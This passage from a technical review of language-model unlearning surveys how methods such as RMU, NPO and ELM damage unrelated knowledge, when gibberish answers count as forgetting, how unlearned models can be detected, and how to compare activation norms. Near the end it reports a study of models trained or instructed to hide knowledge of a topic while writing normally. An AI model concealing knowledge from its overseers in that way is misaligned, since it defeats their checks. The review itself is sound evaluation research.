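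Some other scores suggest that the damaged models were not choosing between the options. In one test, the researchers put example WMDP questions, with answers, before each new question. The RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama-3-8B (OrthoGrad is another variant of gradient ascent) all scored either 24.67% or 24.74% on WMDP biology, a difference of one question in 1,273. With the same examples, all four scored exactly 25% on the near-topic questions. Random guessing would produce more varied scores, so the models probably gave the same letter almost every time, which would mean these scores don't measure what the models know.

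The damage may come partly from the settings, since Diamant and colleagues tuned the Llama version themselves, whereas RMU's creators released the Zephyr-7B version. However, the RMU version of Llama-3-8B that Gandikota and colleagues tested had almost the same MMLU score. The damage was even worse in cybersecurity, with scores of 23% on MMLU and 25% on near-topic questions.

### When a harmless question follows a mention of the target

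A model that scores lower on near-topic questions after unlearning may still have the knowledge. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered only 28% of the near-topic biology questions correctly when each appeared alone. When other near-topic questions and their answers came first, it scored 93%, compared with 99% for the original model under the same conditions. Most of the knowledge must still have been there, so the fall was mainly suppression. The ELM version of Llama-3-8B did not recover in this way; its score went from 48% to 46%.

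The same examples lowered the score of RMU's Zephyr-7B model from 47% to 25%. This fits topic-triggered disruption, in which more text about biology causes more disruption. An unrelated question can therefore appear to reveal broad damage if the prompt around it mentions the target topic.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. An RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll, but when the same question followed an introduction containing terms such as "biosecurity", its answer began "This is a saaaa". A model treated with gradient ascent produced strings of symbols or blank lines with or without the introduction. The RMU model's failure therefore depended on the topic, while the gradient ascent model was broken in general.

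They then repeated the comparison on MMLU. The RMU model scored 56.4% on the plain questions but 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each one. Their method, RA², scored 56.6% and 43.0%. RA² pulls activations on forget-set text towards those the model produces on retain-set text, which later layers can still process, whereas RMU uses a random direction. An irrelevant question at the start may lower any model's score a little, so a fair test also gives the original model the longer prompt.

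Ling and colleagues designed another test, which separates the effect of the topic from that of the extra text by putting either a harmless or a hazard-related cue before the same MMLU question. They measure how far the unlearned model's scores for the four options differ from the original model's with each cue. A larger difference with the hazard-related cue indicates that the topic itself causes disruption.

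A check for broad damage should begin with unrelated questions in prompts that do not mention the unlearning target. Adding a mention of the target to the same questions then tests whether that mention disrupts the model's answers.

### How damage fades with distance

WMDP++ has one set of near-topic questions. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) allows a finer measurement because its questions vary in their distance from the topic. It starts from 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions and uses related Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each. Distance depends on how similar two articles' embeddings are, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 352,961 multiple-choice questions from the articles.

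The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For every method, accuracy fell most near the target, and for nearly all of them it recovered with distance. With ELM, accuracy rose smoothly as the questions moved away from the target, which is a sign of side effects around the target. TAR, which is designed to survive later fine-tuning, and GradDiff both caused large drops at every distance, which is a sign of broad damage.

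Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical curves on three other models and concluded that the pattern depends on the method rather than the model. The WMDP++ results do not fit that conclusion well. On near-topic biology, ELM did better than RMU on Llama-3-8B (48% against 26%) but worse on Zephyr-7B (28% against 47%). Separate tuning for each model may explain the reversal.

RippleBench also shows that accuracy falls much less on new questions about the same topics than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings rather than concepts. But the standard WMDP forget set does not include the WMDP questions, so those wordings may not have appeared in the unlearning data. The new questions are based on Wikipedia and may also ask for more general facts than the WMDP questions do. The WMDP++ questions imitate WMDP's technical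 style, which could help explain why accuracy on them falls so far.

Both benchmarks concern hazardous knowledge. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) looked for the same pattern with everyday topics. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten groups by subject and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

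The perplexity ratio is the unlearned model's perplexity on a passage divided by the original model's perplexity on the same passage. It measures how well the model predicts human-written text, whereas R-PPL measures how well the model writes. A ratio of 1 means no change. Gradient ascent on the Llama model gave average ratios of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same group and 2.42 on passages from other groups. The order was the same for all six combinations of model and method, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Gradient ascent on the Qwen model gave a forget-set ratio of 12.85, while the ratios for NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 on both models. Gradient ascent had no retain-set training to limit the damage.

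To check whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, Su and colleagues tested the Llama models treated with gradient ascent on multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The order matches the perplexity results, but 2.9 points is a small fall for a model whose perplexity on text about other subjects had more than doubled. Multiple-choice questions may have missed much of the damage here too. The model may also have become worse at predicting the wording of a passage while keeping most of the facts.

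Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test passages, with more damage when the two were closer. It is unclear how accurate the predictions are. For gradient ascent, they report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.93 in one analysis and 0.54 in another, which covered only the Llama model. They did not test RMU or other methods that act on activations.

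### Charging forgetting with its cost

A method should not get credit for a fall on the target that is part of a general decline. Yüce and colleagues use three scores to account for this:

forget quality = max(0, 1 − *F*ᵤ / *F*ₒ)

retain degradation = max(0, 1 − *R*ᵤ / *R*ₒ)

unlearning quality = max(0, forget quality − retain degradation)

*F* and *R* are a judge model's grades for answers to forget-set and retain-set questions, and the subscripts stand for the unlearned and original models. For *F*, the researchers ask each question in several wordings, with and without example questions in front, and keep the highest grade so that a model gets no credit for forgetting only one wording. For *R*, they average the grades over the wordings.

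On RWKU, GradDiff has a forget quality of 81.9%, meaning its grade on the forget set fell to 18.1% of the original model's. Its retain degradation is 36.7%, so its unlearning quality is 81.9% − 36.7% = 45.2%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer refusals, has a forget quality of 12.3% and a retain degradation of 17.0%. The difference is negative, so its unlearning quality is zero.

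A broken model can still get a high unlearning quality score. On TOFU, JensUn scores 88.3% and RMU 85.9%, although the JensUn model's win rate on general instructions is only 11. TOFU's retain-set questions are about other invented authors, and the JensUn model still answers most of them acceptably. The score therefore needs to be paired with a test of writing on unrelated prompts.

The choice of retain set can also decide the result. Applying the same formulas to the WMDP++ scores of RMU on Zephyr-7B, after subtracting the 25 points a model would get by guessing, gives a forget quality of 1 − 6.7/40.9, or 84%. Retain degradation is 3% with MMLU as the retain set but 70% with the near-topic questions, which lowers unlearning quality from 81% to 14%.

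Su and colleagues make a similar correction using the loss. They divide the increase in log perplexity on a test set by the increase on the forget set. A result near 0 means selective unlearning, and a result near 1 means that the loss rose as much on the test set as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by an average factor of 2.42 on unrelated passages and 5.20 on the forget set, which gives log 2.42 / log 5.20, or about 0.54. By this measure, more than half of the effect on the forget set was general damage.

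In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a difference instead of a ratio. Their "targeted forgetting effect" is the increase in loss on the requested facts minus the increase on the retain set. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, then used gradient ascent on five of the ten facts for some of those authors. After 60 steps, the average probability of a correct answer had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.31 on the requested facts and to 0.62 on the other facts about the same authors. It had also fallen to 0.66 for authors outside the request, so nearly all of the decline on the other facts was general rather than specific to the authors in the request.

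Kim and colleagues also found that trying to remove knowledge the model never had mostly damaged the rest of the model. When they added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability on the original request fell only slightly further, to 0.29, but on authors outside the request it fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. This could also matter for WMDP, since its forget set consists of specialist papers and a small model may have learned little of what they contain.

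### How much near-topic loss is unavoidable

Even a good method may cause some losses near the target. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so a thorough removal would have to remove some of those pieces too. Other losses are incidental, such as when a method suppresses two subjects together only because they often appear in the same training texts.

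One suspected cause of side effects is entanglement, the extent to which a model uses the same internal structure for the target knowledge and other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the training text.

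To separate biology from other subjects, the training procedure lets biology articles change only a small, reserved part of each layer. The model sometimes processes other articles with that part switched off, so it learns not to rely on that part for other subjects. The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. By three measures of the final layer's activations, biology became more separate from other subjects as this share grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

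The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the side effects at the same level of forgetting, a 0.4 increase in loss on biology text. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the side effects on unrelated text were about four times as large in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With the third method, which pushes the model's weights away from their original values, they were only about 1.3 times as large, a difference within the margin of error.

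The experiment also measured damage on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the methods were not trained to protect. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. RMU showed no clear pattern, perhaps because its side effects were very small in all six models. The special training may have changed more than entanglement, and the models were tiny by current standards. Even so, the experiment gives direct evidence that a model's structure affects how much it loses. Some damage may therefore be unavoidable with today's methods but not inherent in the subject.

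Results for ELM on Zephyr-7B suggest that much of the near-topic loss in WMDP++ was avoidable. When given near-topic examples before the questions, the unlearned model answered 93% of the near-topic questions correctly but only 47% of the WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 99% and 64% with the same examples. The unlearned model could therefore use nearly all of its near-topic knowledge, while much of the target knowledge remained inaccessible. The comparison is only suggestive, because the near-topic questions may have been easier to recover simply because they were easier overall.

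A model trained without the target data would give a better estimate of the unavoidable drop in near-topic performance. Wybitul and colleagues already use such a model to decide when to stop unlearning. They stop once the loss on biology text rises slightly above that of a model trained with biology filtered out, because any further increase reflects damage rather than removal. The same comparison could work for near-topic questions. Any drop that the filtered model also shows comes from never having learned the target, and any further drop in the unlearned model comes from the unlearning method. For WMDP biology, the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the reference, although their filtering was too broad and would overstate the unavoidable drop.

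## What incoherent answers on the targeted topic do and do not show

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of topic-triggered disruption in the chat model Yi-34B after unlearning with RMU. The model answered a question about clustering algorithms clearly and correctly. When asked about a simulated plague attack, it produced fragments of the question and then repeated "Answer".

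Researchers disagree about whether incoherent answers on the targeted topic are an acceptable result of unlearning. Whether such answers show that the knowledge is gone is a separate question, which experiments can help to answer.

### The case for accepting gibberish

*Large Language Model Unlearning* gives an early defence of gibberish answers on the targeted topic. Its method uses only examples of bad answers, so the model can at most learn to stop giving them. Good examples are expensive because people have to write them. The paper argues that a developer with a small budget should stop the harm first, since one harmful answer can destroy a user's trust even after many good ones.

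The paper applies the same reasoning to copyright. Llama 2 was fine-tuned on the first Harry Potter novel, then trained with gradient ascent to unlearn the book. Before unlearning, 81% of attempts to extract passages produced text close enough to the book to count as a leak. Afterwards none did, and the output was mostly a single text character repeated. The quality of the model's continuations of other books barely changed.

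A nonsensical answer also has the advantage that nobody will believe it. Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 method, *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to write about the character as if it had never read the books. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model may describe him as an actor or a writer, which a reader might believe. *Large Language Model Unlearning* treats giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one.

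Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) make a similar argument for a newer method, *BLADE*, which raises the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on forget-set text until it reaches a set fraction of the maximum. When asked for the gender of one of TOFU's invented authors, the resulting model wrote "yourselvesilden" and other non-words, but it still answered retain-set questions coherently. They argue that such output makes it obvious that the knowledge is missing, and that a developer can replace it with "I don't know" before the user sees it.

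However, suppression could produce the same uncertainty, so the output shows only that the model will not give the answer.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that generative models can reproduce copyrighted content that nobody explicitly trained them on. An unlearned model could therefore match a retrained one perfectly and still produce the text that unlearning was supposed to prevent. They would rather judge a model by its outputs than by its match to a retrained model, with a statistical guarantee such as an upper limit on how often it leaks private information. They do not defend gibberish, but a model that produced it could meet such a limit.

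The two standards lead to very different judgments of BLADE's results on KnowUndo, a benchmark about copyright and privacy. A judge model graded how much of the targeted content each model's answers revealed, from 0 to 2. On the copyright questions, the original model averaged 1.50, the retrained model 0.96 and BLADE 0.04. BLADE therefore did much better than retraining by the output standard, but went much too far by the retrained-model standard.

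### The case for a sensible answer

Gandikota and colleagues want an unlearned model to behave like one that never encountered the concept during training. Such a model would still write fluently. They call fluent output on the target concept "seamlessness" and make it one of their four criteria, along with low scores on the target, intact scores elsewhere and resistance to attack.

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, identify two problems with gibberish answers. Gibberish makes the model less useful, since even a model that has never heard of a person should give a plausible answer that fits the question. It can also harm privacy, because a model that produces gibberish when a name is mentioned can reveal that somebody asked for that person's data to be removed.

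The loss of usefulness can extend to harmless questions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that when an RMU model was asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, its answer began with sound advice about washing hands and then deteriorated.

Mekala and colleagues' own method, AltPO, trains the model to replace the forgotten answer with alternatives. For each forget-set question, a language model writes five plausible but false answers. DPO training then makes these answers more likely and the true one less likely, whereas NPO only makes the true answer less likely. Using several false answers keeps the model from becoming confident in any one of them.

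AltPO was tested on TOFU. TOFU's standard measure, forget quality, compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to prewritten true and false answers. Forget quality is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both models' values came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

Mekala and colleagues added two measures based on what the model writes. Forget utility is the share of forget-set answers that a judge model rates as sensible and consistent with the question. Cleanness indistinguishability is another p-value, from comparing the unlearned and retrained models' scores on a gibberish classifier. They also tried R-PPL, but repetitive nonsense scored as fluent under greedy decoding.

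The table gives their results for Llama 2 with 10% of the authors in the forget set. Model utility measures performance on other questions.

| Model | Forget quality | Cleanness indistinguishability | Forget utility | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
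| NPO | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The retrained model was not trained on these authors, yet all its answers are sensible, which supports the claim that missing knowledge does not by itself cause gibberish. NPO passes the standard forget-quality test even though the judge accepts only a fifth of its answers. This is possible because forget quality does not depend on what the model writes. (The paper gives NPO a forget utility of 0.52 in another table and does not explain the difference, but that is still far below the retrained model's.) GradDiff gives almost no sensible answers and still fails the forget-quality test.

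The original model fails cleanness indistinguishability here even though all its answers are sensible, so the test detects differences too small to matter to a reader. Passing the test also does not show that a model has forgotten anything, because the original model gets a perfect 1.0 when the forget set contains only two authors.

### Safety, copyright and privacy

The disagreement over gibberish answers is partly about the purpose of unlearning, since such answers can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) groups TOFU with benchmarks for removing undesired or copyrighted text, and WMDP with those for preventing harmful output.

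The best case for accepting incoherent answers is safety. Li and colleagues designed WMDP to help developers reduce a model's usefulness for malicious purposes, and a person planning an attack gets no help from a string of fragments. Incoherent answers mainly hurt people with harmless questions, for whom a refusal would be clearer. The safety argument also holds only if the model stays broken when someone tries to restore it, and gibberish on ordinary prompts can't show that it will.

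For copyright, whether incoherent answers count as success depends on what the rights holder wants. If they want to stop the model reproducing a book, gibberish is enough, and resemblance to a model retrained without the book may not be, for the reason Alkhatib and colleagues give. If they want to undo the effect of training on the book, the retrained model is the right comparison, and it would answer questions about the book in ordinary sentences.

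Privacy is the strongest reason to want coherent answers from an unlearned model. If a model answers questions about most people but produces nonsense about one, anyone who asks can guess whose data the developer tried to remove. Inventing facts about that person is not a good alternative because they may be defamatory. "I don't know" avoids both problems, as long as the model also says it about people it has never encountered. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or invent an answer, as a retrained model might.

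Even a perfectly worded answer would not fully protect privacy. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct removed text, used access to the weights to recover about 51% of the samples exactly from a model treated with NPO, compared with 5% after retraining.

Researchers' choice of score often determines how incoherent answers count. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that its forget score rewards any text that does not reproduce the answer, including degenerate text, so it reports coherence separately. None of its models refused any of 400 forget-set questions. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, has a grader score answers from 0 to 10 for coherence and tells it to give clear refusals a 9 or 10. Peleg and colleagues ask their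 judge only whether an answer contains gibberish, so a coherent wrong answer passes. Labeling gibberish separately lets readers apply their own standard.

### How ELM trains a model to write like a novice

ELM shows how a developer can train for forgetting and fluency separately. It starts with a text on the target topic and runs the original model on it three times: once as it stands, once after a prefix such as "As an expert in bioweapons:", and once after the same prefix with "novice" in place of "expert". Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. ELM combines them into a target:

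*P*(target) ∝ *P*(original) × (*P*(novice) / *P*(expert))^η

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one, and η is a positive setting that controls how strong the change is. The change shifts probability from tokens an expert would be more likely to write to tokens a novice would be more likely to write. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how far a token shifts the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text, so the original model can itself serve as a classifier for expert knowledge.

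The table works through an invented example with η = 1, in which only two words could follow "Viruses enter cells by binding to".

| Next word | Original | Expert | Novice | Novice / expert | Original × ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptors | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| them | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.91 |

The technical word's probability falls from 60% to 9%. In their experiments, Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, which makes the target far more extreme. If a token is only 1% more probable for the novice than for the expert, its original probability is multiplied by 1.01^500, or about 145. They suggest that an overly aggressive change may explain ELM's lapses in coherence.

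Training adjusts small added matrices in a few early layers to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- The erase term moves the model's predictions on forget-set text towards the target probabilities.
- The retain term keeps its predictions on retain-set text close to the original model's.
- The fluency term trains the model on whole replies to forget-set prompts. The original model generates these replies using the target probabilities, so each new word follows from the ones before it.

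For the fluency term, the procedure also adds a scripted sentence before it generates a reply, calling the concept harmful and proposing a more enjoyable subject. One ELM model, asked about two families of viruses, accordingly wrote "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". The reply is fluent, but it shows that the model recognizes the topic. This is hard to reconcile with the stated ideal, because a model that had never encountered the concept would have no reason to consider it dangerous.

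### Changing coherence without changing forgetting

Gandikota and colleagues removed each term in turn and repeated the training on Zephyr-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the R-PPL of answers to WMDP questions.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| Without the fluency term | 27.6 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
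| Without the erase term | 64.8 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| Without the retain term | 24.3 | 23.6 | 22.0 |

Without the fluency term, the model writes gibberish on the target topic, and its R-PPL is 29.8. Adding the term lowers R-PPL to 11.0 but raises the biology score by only 2.1 points, or about 27 of the 1,273 questions. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Treating gibberish as evidence of removal would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the version without the fluency term had forgotten much more.

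The version without the erase term has the best R-PPL in the table, better even than the original model's. It learned to answer hazardous questions fluently, but it still chooses the right options as often as before. A developer can therefore train a model to pass a coherence test, and a pass is then weak evidence of whether the hazardous knowledge was removed.

On Llama-3-8B, however, fluency training did affect the forgetting score. ELM without the fluency term scored 28% on WMDP biology with an R-PPL of 22.3. With the term at its standard weight, the model scored 37% with an R-PPL of 7.9, and MMLU stayed almost the same. The fluency term may have weakened the forgetting, or both versions may have kept the same knowledge, with the incoherent one too disrupted to use it even on multiple-choice questions. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

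Larger models did not need the term. Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.7% on WMDP biology with an R-PPL of 5.1 when trained without it, and 33.1% with an R-PPL of 4.8 when trained with it. Llama-3-70B gave similar results. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing expert text from novice text, so the erase term alone gives them a more precise target. A model's size, as well as the method, can therefore affect whether it produces gibberish.

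### Fluent models that still know the answers

*Who's Harry Potter?* is a well-known case of fluent output with the knowledge largely intact. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to find distinctive terms in the books and propose generic replacements. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books to find which words became more likely. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict the generic alternatives.

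Gandikota and colleagues tested the released model, a version of Llama-2-7B-chat, on four-option questions about the Harry Potter books and compared it with models they had treated with RMU and ELM.

| Model | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

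The *Who's Harry Potter?* model writes as fluently as the original, but its score on Harry Potter questions fell by only 7.8 points. It kept about 81% of the original's score above the 25 points available from guessing, compared with about 32% for ELM. Its MMLU score also fell, by 3.9 points, so part of the small drop on Harry Potter may come from general damage. The questions test recognition, so the model may be worse at recalling the same facts in its own words.

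R-PPL hardly helps to compare these four models, because all the values lie between 3.4 and 3.7 while the scores on the target range from 38.3 to 66.4. The *Who's Harry Potter?* and ELM models have the same R-PPL, although they differ by 20 points in what they can still answer. The results also show that RMU does not always produce gibberish on the target. Gandikota and colleagues found no RMU settings that worked well here, but say that a more thorough search might find some.

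Mekala and colleagues similarly found, using TOFU, that teaching a model new answers did not make it forget the old ones. They trained one model only to produce the false answers, without making the true ones less likely, a procedure they describe as close to Eldan and Russinovich's. The judge accepted 87% of its answers as sensible, but its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁵, a clear failure. A version of AltPO without the step that suppresses true answers had 95% of its answers accepted and also failed, with a forget quality of about 10⁻¹².

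### Recognizing an unlearned model from its output

If unlearned models behaved as though they had never learned the target topic, it should be hard to tell that anyone had altered them. Chen and colleagues tested how easily a classifier could tell. They used RMU and NPO to remove the WMDP topics from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then collected answers from each original model and its unlearned versions.

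For each model and method, one classifier was trained on the text of the answers and another on the activations just before the model converts them into token probabilities. The training data covered 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. The tests used new questions from both benchmarks, as well as prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Random guessing would be right half the time.

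The table gives the accuracy of the text classifiers in per cent.

| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| All four models, NPO | 99.7–100 | 98.9–99.9 | 99.2–99.7 |

RMU models' text is easy to recognize on the targeted topic because they produce gibberish. On unrelated prompts, the accuracy of identifying them from text ranges from chance for Zephyr-7B to 95.8% for Yi-34B. Classifiers trained on activations rather than text identified RMU models with at least 98% accuracy on all three kinds of prompt.

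NPO models are easy to recognize from any text, largely because NPO did more damage than RMU. NPO cut Yi-34B's MMLU score from 72.4% to 41.5%, while RMU left it at 70.6%. On the other three models, NPO lowered MMLU by 5 to 11 points and RMU lowered it by 1 to 4. A classifier that recognizes an NPO model from its answers to unrelated questions may therefore be detecting broad damage rather than anything specific to the targeted topic.

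Damage to fluency can't explain every case. When the RMU version of Yi-34B answered MMLU questions, the perplexity of its answers, measured with the small model GPT-2, was indistinguishable from that of the original model's answers. The text classifier still classified 95.8% of those answers correctly, so unlearning had changed something about the model's writing that perplexity did not capture.

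The classifiers also seem to use different clues on different topics, so one that has learned to detect gibberish on the targeted topic is of little use on others. When Chen and colleagues trained them only on RMU models' answers to WMDP questions, accuracy stayed above 91% on new WMDP questions but fell to between 52% and 61% on MMLU for the three models they report.

"Unlearning Isn't Invisible" concludes that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The evidence is limited, because the four models come from different families and RMU's settings varied greatly between them. The factor that sets the length of RMU's random target vector was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B. The stronger traces in the larger models could come from these settings as well as from size.

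Detection also depends on which model's activations the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B's activations detected RMU in Yi-34B with 98.9% accuracy, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B's reached only 52.4%. The main experiments compare unlearned models with their originals, so they do not establish that the traces are unique to unlearning. Fine-tuning the originals on harmless text for a similar number of steps would help show how much of the difference comes from extra training of any kind.

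Traces of unlearning matter most for privacy and for released models. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to find models worth attacking. They also built a detector that predicts whether a prompt belongs to the forgotten topic. It uses features such as the entropy of the model's predictions, and was right more than 70% of the time. Making the model's text coherent would not remove this risk if the attacker had the weights. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) describes a way to identify the concepts erased from an image generator by comparing its weights with the public original, without generating any images.

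A model whose writing looks normal may have forgotten nothing. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect models that were hiding knowledge of a topic from stories the models wrote on unrelated subjects. Classifiers recognized models trained to hide the topic about 98% of the time, which Ashok and colleagues attribute to less fluent and more repetitive writing. For models that were only instructed to hide the topic, accuracy was 63%, and it was no better than chance for those with 70 billion parameters or more. The instruction didn't change the weights, so the models that were hardest to detect still had all their knowledge.

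## How to compare activation sizes with the original model

All the tests described so far depend on a model's answers, and a developer can train a model to give answers that pass them. Activation norms are measured inside the model as it produces an answer, so they can show changes that the text does not. A single norm is hard to interpret because typical values differ between models, layers and tokens, so researchers compare the unlearned model's norms with the original model's.

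### Computing the norm ratio

The comparison has four steps:

1. Collect three groups of texts: forget-set prompts, near-topic prompts and unrelated prompts.
2. Convert each text to tokens once, and run exactly the same tokens through both models.
3. After every layer, record the residual-stream vector for each token and compute its length.
4. Divide the unlearned model's length by the original model's length at the same layer and token.

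For layer ℓ and token *t*, this gives

norm ratio = ‖*h*ᵤ(ℓ, *t*)‖ / ‖*h*ₒ(ℓ, *t*)‖

where *h* is the residual-stream vector, the double bars mean its length, and the subscripts stand for the unlearned and original models. A ratio of 1 means that the length has not changed.

Results for the three groups should be kept separate. A ratio of 2 on forget-set prompts and 1 on the other two groups fits disruption triggered by the topic, while a ratio of 2 on all three points to broad damage. If the groups are equally large, pooling them in the first case gives an average of 1.33, the same as if activations had grown by a third on every prompt. The near-topic group shows how far a change spreads beyond the target.

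### Why both models need the same text

Norms measured on each model's own answers to the prompts are hard to compare, because a damaged model often repeats itself, and repetition raises norms even in an undamaged model. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 inputs that repeated one word many times in a row. In an early layer, the norm of the repeated word rose with the number of repetitions until it was close to that of the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that usually opens the input and has a far larger norm than ordinary words.

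They traced the effect to the first attention layer, which can't distinguish a long run of identical tokens from the first token of a text. As a result, a few neurons that enlarge the first token's vector also enlarge the vectors of the repeated tokens. Switching off those neurons greatly reduced the norms.

Activation norms measured on each model's own output mix the effect of the changed weights with the effect of the changed text. To study norms during an answer, researchers can run one model's answer through both models.

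Both models need identical inputs, including special tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) describes an input whose first punctuation mark had extremely large activations. Adding a beginning-of-sequence token moved them to that token. If only one run includes the token, the norms can differ greatly even between two copies of the same model.

### Last token or average

Researchers have to choose which of a prompt's tokens to measure. The last token is a common choice because its activations can contain information from the whole prompt, and the model uses its final vector to predict the first token of the answer. But each prompt then gives only one measurement, which may depend on whether the prompt ends in a word, a full stop or a line break.

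Averaging over all tokens uses more data but can dilute the effect. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the target can't affect activations before its first mention. For example, if the target first appears at the 16th token of a 20-token prompt, and the ratio is 1 before that token and 3 from there on, the average ratio is 1.5, half the ratio at the last token.

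Another choice is whether to average the lengths of the token vectors or the vectors themselves. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) averages the vectors of all tokens and then computes the length of the result. This gives a smaller number, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out. The length of the average can also change when no token's vector changes length. For example, if a prompt has two tokens with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), both have length 5, but their average is (3.5, 0.5), which has length 3.54. If unlearning turns the second vector so that both are (3, 4), the average has length 5, which is 1.41 times its length in the original model.

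The choice of procedure matters for RMU, which trains the model to push the activations of all forget-set tokens in the same direction. Norms from the two procedures are not comparable, and Gandikota and colleagues do not say how they combined tokens in their comparison.

### Rescaling before each block

Each transformer layer has two blocks, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Most current language models rescale the residual-stream vector before each block receives it. A widely used way to do this is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector *x* with *n* numbers, it computes

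RMSNorm(*x*)ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ / RMS(*x*), with RMS(*x*) = √( (1/*n*) Σ *x*ⱼ² )

where *g*ᵢ is a weight that the model learns for each position in the vector. RMS, the root mean square, is the vector's length divided by √*n*. Doubling every number in *x* also doubles RMS(*x*), so the two changes cancel and the block receives the same input as before. LayerNorm, an older alternative that also subtracts the mean, has the same property. In practice, models add a tiny constant under the square root, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, but this matters only for vectors of almost no length.

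The table shows what happens to the two-number vector (3, 4) if unlearning rotates it or doubles it. All the learned weights are set to 1.

| Vector | Length | Norm ratio | Angle to the original | Input to the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), original | 5 | – | – | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 1 | 90° | (1.13, −0.85) |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 2 | 0° | (0.85, 1.13) |

An activation vector can have a norm ratio of 1 and still give the next block a completely different input from the original model's, or have a ratio of 2 and give it the same input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) accordingly describes a transformer's computation as depending far more on the vector's direction than on its size.

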